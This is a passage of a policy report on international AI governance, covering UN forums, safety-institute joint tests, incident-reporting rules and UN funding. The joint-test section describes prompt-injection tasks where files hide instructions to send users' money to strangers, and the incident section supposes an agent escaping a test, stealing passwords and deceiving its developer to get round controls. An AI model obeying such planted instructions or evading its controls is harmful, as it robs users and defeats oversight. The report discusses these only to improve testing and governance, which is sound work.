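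However, the Council of Europe needed little persuading, since it had declared its support for network neutrality in 2010 and had commissioned the report from Belli and van Bergen, who were already advising it. The IGF's Dynamic Coalition on Network Neutrality provided a place to test the draft with a wider group. Its members acknowledged in the *Report of the Annual Meeting held at the IGF 2015* that the IGF community as a whole had never validated the model, mainly because no official process existed for discussing such texts. The guidelines were only a recommendation to member states, and they took two and a half years from the first draft.

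The IGF's policy network on AI could copy the method. It could, for instance, draft a common form for describing safety tests and take comments from developers and from the governments that would read the forms. It would first need to find a counterpart to the Council of Europe, a body that already wants such a text and has the authority to adopt it.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France tried to bring experts and governments together in a single organisation. In 2018 they proposed an "International Panel on AI" modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States held back at first because it worried about heavy-handed rules, but it joined in time for the launch in June 2020. The organisation, by then renamed the Global Partnership on AI, had fourteen countries and the European Union as founding members.

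Ministers sat on the council of the Global Partnership on AI. Experts from universities, companies, unions and civil society worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, supported the experts, and the OECD housed the secretariat. The experts had a strong role in drafting, but only for their own reports, which no government had a duty to act on.

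The experts produced studies, practical guides and pilot projects. In 2023 one project proposed that companies should release a powerful generative model only if they also provided a reliable way to detect its output. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. EU lawmakers had begun working on transparency rules before the project reported, so the similarity between the two ideas does not show who influenced whom. Unlike in the network neutrality case, no sentence was copied from one text to the other.

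By 2024 the partnership had 29 members, most of which also belonged to the OECD. The OECD had its own AI principles, a committee of officials working on AI and a network of experts, so the same governments were supporting two groups that did similar work. In July 2024 they combined the two under the partnership's name, with 44 members on an equal footing and one community of experts.

The merger removed some duplication and put the experts closer to officials who write guidance for governments. It also made the experts somewhat less independent, and the new body still leaves out China and nearly all low-income countries. The original design had a more basic weakness in that nobody was waiting for the partnership's reports. The climate panel, by contrast, reports to governments that need its findings for the treaty negotiations they hold every year.

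### The Partnership on AI and AI for Good

The Partnership on AI is a separate organisation, despite the similar name. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its head, Rebecca Finlay, chaired the Dialogue's safety discussion. AI for Good is a summit that the ITU has run since 2017, mainly to promote uses of AI in fields such as health and disaster relief.

| | Partnership on AI | AI for Good |
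|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | More than 100 member organisations, including companies, universities, media and civil-society groups | Anyone who registers, including governments |
| How companies can influence it | Seats on the board and staff in the working groups | Speaking slots, exhibition stands and sponsorship |
| What it produces | Detailed guidance that companies may adopt | Demonstrations, training, contacts and general statements |

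The Partnership on AI deals more directly with what developers do. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing advanced models that is specific enough for an engineer to use, with stricter precautions for more capable models and more open kinds of release. But companies helped write it and can choose whether to follow it. Access Now, a digital-rights group, left in 2020 because it had not seen membership change how the companies behaved. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, left the same year, so the Partnership is a poor place to settle anything between American and Chinese developers.

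AI for Good has a far wider reach. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports that the 2025 summit's governance day drew on more than ten thousand participants from around 170 countries. One of its ten points is that "governance that affects all should be shaped by all". The statement calls for risk assessments of powerful models, but it names no company and sets no deadline, so no developer could be found in breach of it. Companies therefore had little reason to influence the wording. They gain more from the summit itself, where officials from countries without an AI industry can see their products.

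### The complaints in Geneva

AI for Good opened on 7 July 2026, the second day of the UN Dialogue, and was still running on 8 July, when 180 people met elsewhere in Geneva to discuss how to improve AI governance. They complained about the clash, saying that so many separate and overlapping meetings made it hard to follow the conversations that mattered. One working group also found AI for Good disconnected from discussions of governance.

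Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) records that several civil-society organisations had no chance to engage with the Dialogue, and that some participants found its consultations "more monologue than dialogue". These participants did not know how the organisers had selected contributors or what they had done with submissions. People living near data centres, and people whose data AI companies use, were largely absent. Participants also thought that money was the biggest part of the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and that international meetings rarely discussed it productively.

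The working groups met under a rule against attributing remarks, so readers cannot tell how many people made a given complaint. Civil society was also the largest group present, and would naturally notice its own exclusion first. But Egriselda López, one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, confirmed part of the criticism, saying that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers.

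One proposed solution, a "Citizens' Track", would support hundreds of local assemblies on AI and connect them to the next Dialogue through "docking points". These assemblies could tell governments a lot about AI in clinics, schools and welfare offices, but less about how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Unless somebody at the docking point has to reply, the assemblies would be in the same position as the organisations that sent written submissions this year.

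### Capture by well-funded companies

Only 17 of the 180 people counted in Geneva came from industry, which doesn't support the fear that companies will take over forums that admit them. However, companies can have influence even with few representatives present.

Influence in the IGF's advisory group can be unequal even when seats are balanced. Members are unpaid, though some can get help with travel, and they are expected to attend up to three meetings in person each year and the annual forum, and to work online in between. A large company can make this part of an employee's job, while a small charity may have to do without one of its few staff. The group's terms of reference also ask members to look for new donors to the IGF, which is awkward because they also choose the programme. The Internet Governance Forum's *MAG 2022 Members* lists that year's chair as a former senior director at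 Microsoft. His former job does not prove bias, and the Secretary-General chose him, but critics of the IGF will notice it.

With frontier AI, the more serious problem is unequal access to information. If only developers know what a safety test costs or how often a model fails it, they can defeat a proposal by calling it unworkable, and critics can't check the claim. Adding seats for civil society would not solve this, but giving independent researchers access to the models might.

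Keeping companies out of these forums would be worse than including them, because only they can change how they train and test their systems. One of the Geneva groups pointed out that frontier laboratories often welcome outside pressure because it helps to justify changes internally. A safety team that wants another month of testing has a better case if governments and competitors expect it too. The best arrangement is probably to let developers help draft technical requirements, make them declare their interests, and leave decisions about acceptable risk to others.

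### Participation without effect

The objection that participation is token has more support. It is what people in Geneva complained about, and nothing in the IGF's permanent mandate or the Dialogue's rules prevents it. Organisers have three main remedies.

Rein Tammsaar, the Dialogue's other co-chair, said there had been efforts to fund travel to Geneva for participants who could not afford it. But travel funding does not help people who cannot follow a discussion in English. López found the regional consultations especially effective for this reason, and they also reach more people for the same money.

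Balancing seats among governments, companies and civil society prevents any one group from controlling the agenda, as long as the seats carry some power. The advisory group of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) chooses the forum's sessions, so balancing its seats achieves much more than balancing the speakers on a panel.

**Published responses** would do the most to address the complaint. The climate panel already publishes them, and its 2021 volume on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments on drafts, which the panel published with the authors' replies. The Dialogue received about 1,500 submissions. Its staff could group similar ones and answer each group in a paragraph, even if the answer is that governments have excluded the subject. Senders could use the replies to decide whether to improve their argument, find a government to sponsor their proposal or take it elsewhere, though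 a reply cannot make anyone accept it.

Switzerland could try this before its AI summit in June 2027. A Swiss official told the Geneva meeting that his government would involve outside groups from the start and work through existing communities. It could also promise to publish what it does with their advice.

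## Linking rules, tests and incident reports

A developer that sells one AI model in ten countries may have to explain the same safety test in ten formats to officials who define "safe" differently. Opening a forum to more people will not fix this unless participants compare the rules line by line, agree on how to run the tests, and design forms that officials in more than one country will accept.

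### Five kinds of link

Governments can link their rules in five ways. Shared terms demand the least trust and mutual recognition the most.

| Link | What the parties have to do | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Agree on definitions and use them in their own texts | Disputes that turn out to be about words |
| Mapping table | Publish their rules in detail, match them duty by duty, and update the table when a rule changes | Legal research by companies and officials |
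| Comparable tests | Use the same tasks and scoring, on the same version of a model | Repeat testing, and apparent differences between models that really come from the method |
| Common report format | Ask for the same facts in the same order, and give up some questions of their own | Writing a separate report for each government |
| Mutual recognition | Accept a foreign result as if it were their own | The second test or inspection altogether |

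A mapping table sets each duty in one country's law beside the closest duty in another's and marks what is missing. Suppose one country requires developers to test whether a model can help hackers, and another requires the same test but with outside testers. The table would show a partial match, and a developer could satisfy both laws by hiring outside testers once. Publishing the table doesn't commit either government to anything, so each can still ask for its own test.

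A government that agrees to mutual recognition gives up the freedom to reject another government's findings, so it has to live with that government's mistakes. In 1998 the United States and the European Union signed a mutual recognition agreement that covered inspections of drug factories. American regulators then had to check that each EU country's inspectors were good enough, and they did not finish until 2019. Recognising safety tests of frontier AI would require similar checks on the staff, methods and independence of foreign testing institutes. No two governments appear to have done this yet.

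A company can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, and accreditation bodies in many countries recognise each other's work on such certificates. But the auditor checks how the company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe.

### Forty-five tables or ten

Mapping rule sets to each other takes more work as their number grows, because each pair needs its own table. For *n* rule sets, that means *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, so ten rule sets need 45.

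The alternative is to match every rule set to one common reference, which takes one table per rule set, or ten in this case. A lawyer can then compare Kenya's rules with Korea's by looking up both in the reference. An eleventh country would add ten tables under direct mapping but only one under the common reference, and a country that amended its law would have to revise one table instead of nine. The method has no advantage for small groups, since three rule sets need three tables either way.

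The safety baseline that Rebecca Finlay proposed at the UN Dialogue could serve as such a reference. Whether it would save any work depends on three things.

**A vague reference saves no work.** Suppose the reference requirement is to "keep records of how the system behaves". A law that requires six months of logs and a law that requires ten years of logs both match it. The lawyer still has to compare the two laws directly to tell whether a company that obeys one has obeyed the other. If that happens with every pair, the governments end up with 55 tables, ten linking their laws to the reference and 45 comparing the laws with each other, which the reference was meant to make unnecessary.

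**A reference cannot link rules with different purposes.** The EU AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, so software that unfairly rejects job applicants is one of its central concerns. California's frontier AI law deals with catastrophes and does not cover this software. An accurate table comparing the two laws would leave California's entry for it blank. The blank is useful information, but it doesn't reduce the number of duties a company has to meet.

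**A major jurisdiction may ignore the reference.** If one of the ten stays out, the other nine need nine tables to link their rules to the reference and nine more to compare themselves with the absentee, 18 in total. If two stay out, the total is 25. That is still well below 45, but some tables matter more than others. If the absentees are the United States and China, the reference links the other eight jurisdictions' rules to each other but not to those of the countries where most frontier developers are based.

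### The network of AI safety institutes

Countries have linked their AI tests more closely than their AI laws. In November 2024 ten governments, counting the EU as one, set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

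The network's new name omits "safety". Its members also have different interests in the network. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American member, said its centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Other members presumably also advocate for their own countries' interests, without saying so publicly.

The network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later test in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study from November.

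### What the third joint test found

All ten members except the United States took part in the third test. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe it as an attempt to improve testing methods more than to rank models. That reading is right because the agents of late 2026 are much more capable than those tested.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes took tasks from public collections, Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, and native speakers checked translations from English into eight other languages. That gave 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests in which a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, and an agent passed by completing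 the request without following that instruction. The agents used simulated tools.

Two models acted as agents, and two other models and human reviewers judged their behaviour. According to the human reviewers, the stronger agent passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%. Even the highest of these scores was below the lowest category score in the previous exercise, which tested only conversation, though the models and tasks had also changed.

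The automated judges were a bigger worry for comparing tests. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, and they were usually more lenient than people. In one case, they classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on an automated judge might get much less reliable results in the languages its people speak than in English.

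Canada's team found that hidden instructions fooled the agents less often in Farsi than in English. But the agents also failed more often to use their tools in Farsi, and the team suspected that they weren't competent enough in the language to carry out the malicious instructions. If so, they would become less safe as their Farsi improved. An agent can therefore pass a safety test in some languages because it is incompetent rather than cautious.

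The institutes also disagreed about what counted as a failure. For example, people from different countries could reasonably disagree about whether it is a leak if an agent sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and the pass rate changes with the answer. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test starts.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand, in which three institutes gave two openly released models 119 practice hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see whether small differences in set-up between institutes would change the results, and found that they mostly would not. The choice of task collection mattered far more than the prompt or the tools.

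Faults in the test environment caused more trouble. On one of the two task collections, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions named the file agents had to open as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone spoiled four of the ten attempts. The report also mixes up two models. In the detailed analysis, Model E gets worse when the testers make its answers more random, but the key findings list this result under Model F, so a regulator who read only the key findings would adjust the wrong model.

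Finding these problems makes the exercise more useful, because a single institute might have missed half of them. The problems also show how far the members are from mutual recognition. With 156 tasks and one run of each, a gap of two percentage points between languages is about three tasks.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues coded every member's role in the three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya's role grew from marking answers to writing tasks, but there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three. There is no such record for Canada either, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

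This matters for mutual recognition because an institute that has only done translation and marking can judge the answers it was given but cannot repeat the test when the developer releases a new version. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Britain and Singapore could do this at modest cost in the next exercise, since the cybersecurity strand used models that anyone can download.

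### A shared method, with large exclusions

In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers, and distinguishes scoring from prompting, which people often confuse. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts can vary, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform poorly. Testers should adapt the prompt when they want to measure the most a model can do, and keep it fixed when they want to know whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another.

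The guide leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These tests are the most directly relevant to the agent incidents of 2026. The members had reason to start with the easier methods, which new testers will probably use first, and they plan to pay particular attention to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

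Work on common report formats has also made little progress. After the network's December 2025 meeting, participants agreed that evaluators should state their purpose and explain their methods so that others can repeat the work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that they did not agree on how flexible a report template should be or what testers should share.

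### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD runs the main common reporting format for companies, the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process. It launched the framework in February 2025, and developers use it to describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with a simpler form, for smaller companies and firms that use AI built by others. More than 50 companies have pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026).

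The framework saves companies some work because the OECD has aligned the questions with several existing risk management systems. But the answers are hard to compare. Observatorio Global UDLAP, based at a Mexican university, notes that companies in the first round mostly described their practices in general terms and gave few numbers. A company can answer a question about testing by listing its tests or by saying only that it tests models "rigorously".

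The OECD does not certify the answers, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says that being listed on the OECD's website is not an endorsement. A regulator who accepted a Hiroshima report in place of a national one would be relying on the company's own account. The new version may make reports even harder to compare, since a frontier laboratory and a small firm with a customer-service chatbot now answer under the same framework. Requiring frontier developers to report a few numbers, such as how many days outside testers had with a model before release, would help more than recruiting another 50 companies.

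### Are standards neutral?

Technical standards are the obvious candidates for a common reference because they are more detailed than diplomatic declarations. The dominant standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the ITU. In December 2025 they issued a joint Seoul Statement at a summit with more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). They promised to take account of AI's social effects in their standards and to study how standards and human rights affect each other, but these promises concern how the bodies will work and are not requirements that an engineer can test a model against.

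The three bodies also run a shared database, the ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, which grew out of the Global Digital Compact. It lists more than 870 standards and related publications, some unfinished, and sorts them by industry and use. An official in a small ministry can find out in minutes that several standards cover medical AI, but would still need a mapping table to learn whether a product that meets one of them also meets another.

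The main objection to relying on standards is that they are not neutral. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, argues that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. His example is F.748.44, an ITU standard from March 2025 for benchmarking the large models that other AI products are built on. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn it into a testing system that its backers call global public infrastructure. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on security standards, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues have planned and organised.

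Stokel-Walker is right, and the fault is not limited to China. The scoring tools in the network's joint test came from the leading institutes and worked worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues caution that the records cannot prove that the tools worked worst in these languages because of where they came from.

A common reference can be useful without being neutral. Pilots and air traffic controllers from many countries communicate in English, which favours native speakers but still prevents crashes. The same is true of file formats and most definitions, but not of standards that contain a judgement about harm, such as whether criticism of a government counts as dangerous content. For these, a standards body could agree on how testers run a test and report the result, and leave each government to set its own pass mark. Governments would then recognise each other's measurements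 even if their values differed.

### How a shared incident report would work

Tests are meant to find problems before release, but some appear only afterwards, and journalists notice many of those. The media reported an average of 92 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Some of that rise must reflect growing interest in AI, and the count misses anything companies keep to themselves.

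Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list a system's policy goal as one of seven things its designers have to consider, and much of the rest depends on it. A system that exists to warn people needs speed, while one that produces statistics needs consistency. For reports to cross borders, governments would have to settle six matters:

1. **Definition.** Which events count? The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to one.
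2. **Threshold.** If it is too low, officials drown in reports of rude chatbots. If it is too high, they never hear about near misses.
3. **Reporter.** The developer usually knows most about the cause but has most to lose. Users and outside researchers may notice harm that the developer has missed.
4. **Recipient.** A report needs to reach an office where somebody can understand it and is on duty.
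5. **Confidentiality.** A report may contain trade secrets, or enough detail for a reader to repeat an attack.
6. **Follow-up.** Somebody has to decide who else should know, and check that the developer has fixed the fault.

The OECD also designed a common form for reporting AI incidents. Its staff cut 88 possible items to 29, and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers these as a global benchmark. Governments can adopt the form and still respond to incidents under their own laws. The table compares the form with two laws that cover frontier developers.

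| | OECD framework | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None, unless a government adopts it | Binding | Binding since January 2026 |
| What counts | Actual harm, with potential harm as a separate category | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model |
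| Who reports | For each government to decide | The developer | The developer; the public may also report |
| Who receives it | For each government to decide | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | None | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
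| Confidentiality | Under national law | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Follow-up | Under national law | The AI Office can demand information and corrective measures | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027; the attorney general can seek fines |

New York has passed a similar law with a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which takes effect in January 2027.

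An AI agent might escape from a test and copy passwords from another company's server without hurting anyone. Under the OECD's definitions, this is an incident if the company suffered a loss, and otherwise a hazard. A developer that has signed the EU's code would probably have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In California, it would have to report only if the agent had deceived the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer might therefore have to report the event in the EU but not in California. A common form would not change this, because the two sets of rules require reports of different events.

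Sending a report abroad is even harder. California's law lets the emergency office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign authorities. EU officials may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that protects it. There is also little guidance on when to share reports abroad; Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination.

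California's emergency office may decide that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's own, which lets developers comply with the federal rule instead. This recognition is one-way and requires a federal rule that is strict enough. A government outside the United States could similarly accept Californian or European reports without waiting for a treaty.

AI Safety Asia (2026), a campaign group, argues that joint testing would help here too, because officials who have tested a model together will call each other in a crisis. That seems plausible, but the group gives no example of this.

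### What a neutral forum could add

The obvious first step for a UN forum is to agree on terms. China and India are outside the network of institutes, and most developing countries are outside the OECD, so neither body can claim to define terms for everyone. In their consultations before the Compact review, governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident and a few levels of severity, borrowing most of the wording from the OECD. A government that would resent adopting a definition written by rich countries might accept the same words if it had a say in choosing them.

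A forum open to every country can also find people the institutes lack. The third joint test covered Hindi and Telugu, which hundreds of millions of people speak, but no Indian institute was among the members. The scientific panel or the Dialogue's co-chairs could invite universities in countries without a member institute to write and check tasks, though the institutes would also have to let them run the models.

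It would be even easier for UN staff to publish the mapping tables, including the blank rows, and a list of governments that accept each other's reports. A company could still ignore the list, but it could no longer credibly tell a small country that no other government asks for a particular test.

A UN forum cannot do the testing itself. Developers would be much less willing to share unreleased models with a body that answers to 193 governments than with a few national institutes. Some tests also have to stay secret. Testing whether a model can help somebody make a dangerous virus requires questions with correct answers, and publishing these would help people who want to make one and let developers train their models to pass. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold such material.

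The same limit applies to incident reports. A report that explained exactly how an agent broke into a bank would be dangerous to circulate among 193 governments, at least until other banks had fixed the same vulnerability. The forum could instead circulate a short notice with the date, the type of system, the type of harm and the name of the institute that holds the full report. A ministry in Barbados would then know which institute to contact, but the institute would still decide how much to tell it.

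## Who pays for coordination

Coordination requires paid staff to draw up mapping tables and pass on incident notices. The General Assembly gave neither the Dialogue nor the Panel a budget when it created them in August 2025. Within weeks, the Secretary-General proposed cutting almost a fifth of the posts in the UN's regular budget.

The funding shortage affects some functions much more than others. A two-day meeting or a review of existing research by forty experts costs little, but giving dozens of poor countries the people and computing power to act on that research would cost billions of dollars.

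### Five sources of money

| Source | Continuity | Independence | Choice of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues, which UN members must pay | Good on paper, but members pay late | No donor can attach conditions, though a large payer can withhold money | A committee of governments decides |
| Voluntary gifts | Lasts as long as the donor's interest | A donor can decline to renew | Donors often name the project they want |
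| Host-country payments | One meeting at a time | The host can influence the guest list | Favours events over the work between them |
| Company sponsorship | Depends on a marketing budget | Weakest when the forum discusses the sponsor's products | Favours exhibitions and training |
| Seconded staff, whom another organisation lends and pays | Ends when the employer recalls them | The employer still controls their careers | Depends on which skills the employer can spare |

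Assessed dues look like the safest source of funding. *UN80 reform* (2026), by IDPC, a network of drug-policy groups, explains how governments allocate them. The Secretary-General proposes a budget, an advisory committee recommends changes, and member states decide. This keeps an office from depending on a single donor, but one large member can still disrupt its work by paying late. The United States owes 22% of the regular budget, or about $760 million for 2026. If that money doesn't arrive, the UN has to slow its spending on everything, including work that every other member supports.

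Host countries normally cover the extra cost of holding a UN meeting away from headquarters, which limits the choice of host to governments that can pay and want the attention. Saudi Arabia, for example, hosted the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in 2024 over the objections of human-rights groups. The Dialogue avoids this problem because the UN General Assembly decided to alternate it between Geneva and New York, each time alongside an existing UN conference. Sharing a venue presumably saves money for the UN and for small delegations, but it also caused the clash with AI for Good that people complained about in July.

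The Panel depends on secretariat staff seconded from the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. This gives it expertise it could not afford to hire, but those officials still work for organisations with their own interests. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how UN bodies respond to shrinking donations by lobbying governments for larger mandates at each other's expense, and by giving advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Even if a seconded official behaves impeccably, their employer could gain or lose work because of what the Panel recommends studying next.

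### "Within existing resources"

In resolution 79/325, governments asked the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue and the Panel "within existing resources and mandates". In UN budgeting, this phrase means that governments are approving work without funding it. Existing staff have to do the new work, and their other work gets less attention. Governments also encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions, including for travel from developing countries, and to disclose them publicly.

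At a press conference in February 2026, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting read the clause to Guterres and told him, "As you and I both know, there are no resources." He added that the UN was talking about running out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue.

According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres replied that there would be many ways to fund something of global interest. He also expected members to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. One of those rules requires the UN to credit unspent money to its members, even if it went unspent because some of them never paid. When Bryce-Pease asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, Guterres said, "Obligations are obligations."

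Bryce-Pease had the stronger argument, because unpaid bills and possible future donations are not existing resources. Still, the clause did not stop the basic work, since the Dialogue took place in July and the Panel published its report on time. It probably hurt the follow-up more, because UN staff who had organised the meeting on top of their other duties had little time to tell 1,500 contributors what had happened to their submissions.

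### What the cuts did to the UN's AI work

Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reports that the United States had withdrawn from several UN agencies and slashed its funding by the time Guterres gave his last address to the General Assembly in September 2026. The UN had already begun cutting costs under UN80, an efficiency programme that Guterres launched in the organisation's eightieth year.

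In his revised budget for 2026, the UN Secretary-General requested 15.1% less money than in 2025 and 18.8% fewer posts, according to the United Nations. This would cut about 2,700 posts, leaving 11,594. The UN's budget advisory committee backed the plan with only minor changes, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80* (2025). Governments then approved a budget that largely followed the plan.

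The total fell by less than these percentages suggest. *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, from the Canadian-based think tank IISD, compares the approved $3.45 billion with about $3.72 billion for 2025, a drop of roughly 7%. Guterres calculated his figures before adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, which may explain much of the difference. Losing posts is more serious for a forum, because it spends most of its money on people's time.

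The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies was short of staff before the cuts began. In late 2024 the Secretary-General asked for about $8.5 million to carry out the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement that contains the Global Digital Compact. The United Nations had identified sixteen paragraphs in the Pact and its annexes that would need resources, five of them in the Compact. According to IISD, governments declined to approve an appropriation of the same size that December. This was almost certainly the Secretary-General's request.

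The budget advisers let the new office convert existing posts but recommended against ten new ones, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. They suggested that it start small and make its case again in the next budget. The first proposal for 2026 included more resources for the office, according to the United Nations, but the UN80 cuts followed, and it is unclear how much of the increase remained. Meanwhile, the office took on the Panel's secretariat and the plan for a global AI fund.

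Guterres also proposed removing 105 posts from the UN human rights office and cutting its budget by 15% from the original 2026 plan. The office knows more than most other parts of the UN about police surveillance, a subject critics said the first Dialogue had neglected.

### Budgets and staff compared

The figures below are approximate, cover different years and pay for different kinds of work.

| Organisation | Annual budget | Staff | Why it is hard to compare |
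|---|---|---|---|
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Unclear after the 2026 cuts | Unclear after the 2026 cuts | Donors may pay for work outside the regular budget |
| The Panel | The resolution sets none | 40 part-time members, with staff from three UN bodies | Other bodies carry much of the cost |
| Internet Governance Forum | A few million dollars, mostly from donors | A small team | Host countries pay for the annual meeting |
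| ITU | 165 million Swiss francs (about $200 million) | About 800 | Most of the work concerns telecommunications, such as radio frequencies |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025–26 (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff | The institute also has access to government computing power |
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025 | Several thousand | This covers half a year, comes from press reports and leaves out other costs |

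In those six months, OpenAI spent 1.9 times as much on research and development as the UN's whole regular budget for 2026. At that pace, it would spend about 150 times as much in a year as the British institute.

These ratios matter more for hiring than for computing power, because a developer can easily outbid an institute or a UN office for someone who understands frontier models. They do not mean that governments need to match a developer's spending, since much of OpenAI's money pays for computing power to build and run models, and testing a model costs far less than training it.

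### The cost of building capacity

Capacity-building is expensive because the work has to happen in each country. Guterres's UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. A typical tier 0 country has an unreliable electricity supply, few AI specialists and no national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

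Private investors mostly avoid countries in the bottom two tiers because they expect too little return. Guterres therefore proposed a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. The money would pay for skills, computing, data and models. A tier 1 country would have basic computing at a university or government institution, some pilot projects, and enough expertise to take part effectively in international talks on AI.

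In New Delhi in February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion, the top of that range, and called it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). That is true only of a company with annual revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon or Alphabet. The target is also 87% of the UN's regular budget for 2026, so assessed dues could not realistically pay for it.

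$3 billion would be a modest sum for the countries receiving it. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally over four years, each would get about $8 million a year, or less than $3 million if the fund raised only $1 billion. Either amount could pay for trained staff and rented computing, but not for a frontier model.

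### Has anyone promised money?

No donor appears to have committed money to the proposed Global AI Fund. In July 2026, Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. He still described it as a proposal at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. The United Nations' progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists a milestone on AI capacity financing as "Completed", but that milestone was to submit a report on financing options.

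That report includes several ideas for raising money. In one, large technology platforms would voluntarily give between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Online shopping worldwide comes to roughly $6 trillion a year, so the scheme would raise about $600 million to $3 billion a year if every seller's platform joined. Universal participation is unlikely because the contributions would be voluntary. The report compares the idea with an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. France, the main contributor, made its charge compulsory.

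Another idea is to copy the bonds that finance vaccines through Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the programme gets the money at once. This still requires governments willing to make the pledges. The method also suits vaccines better than computing, because a vaccine may protect a child for life, while donors could still be paying for AI chips ten years after they became obsolete.

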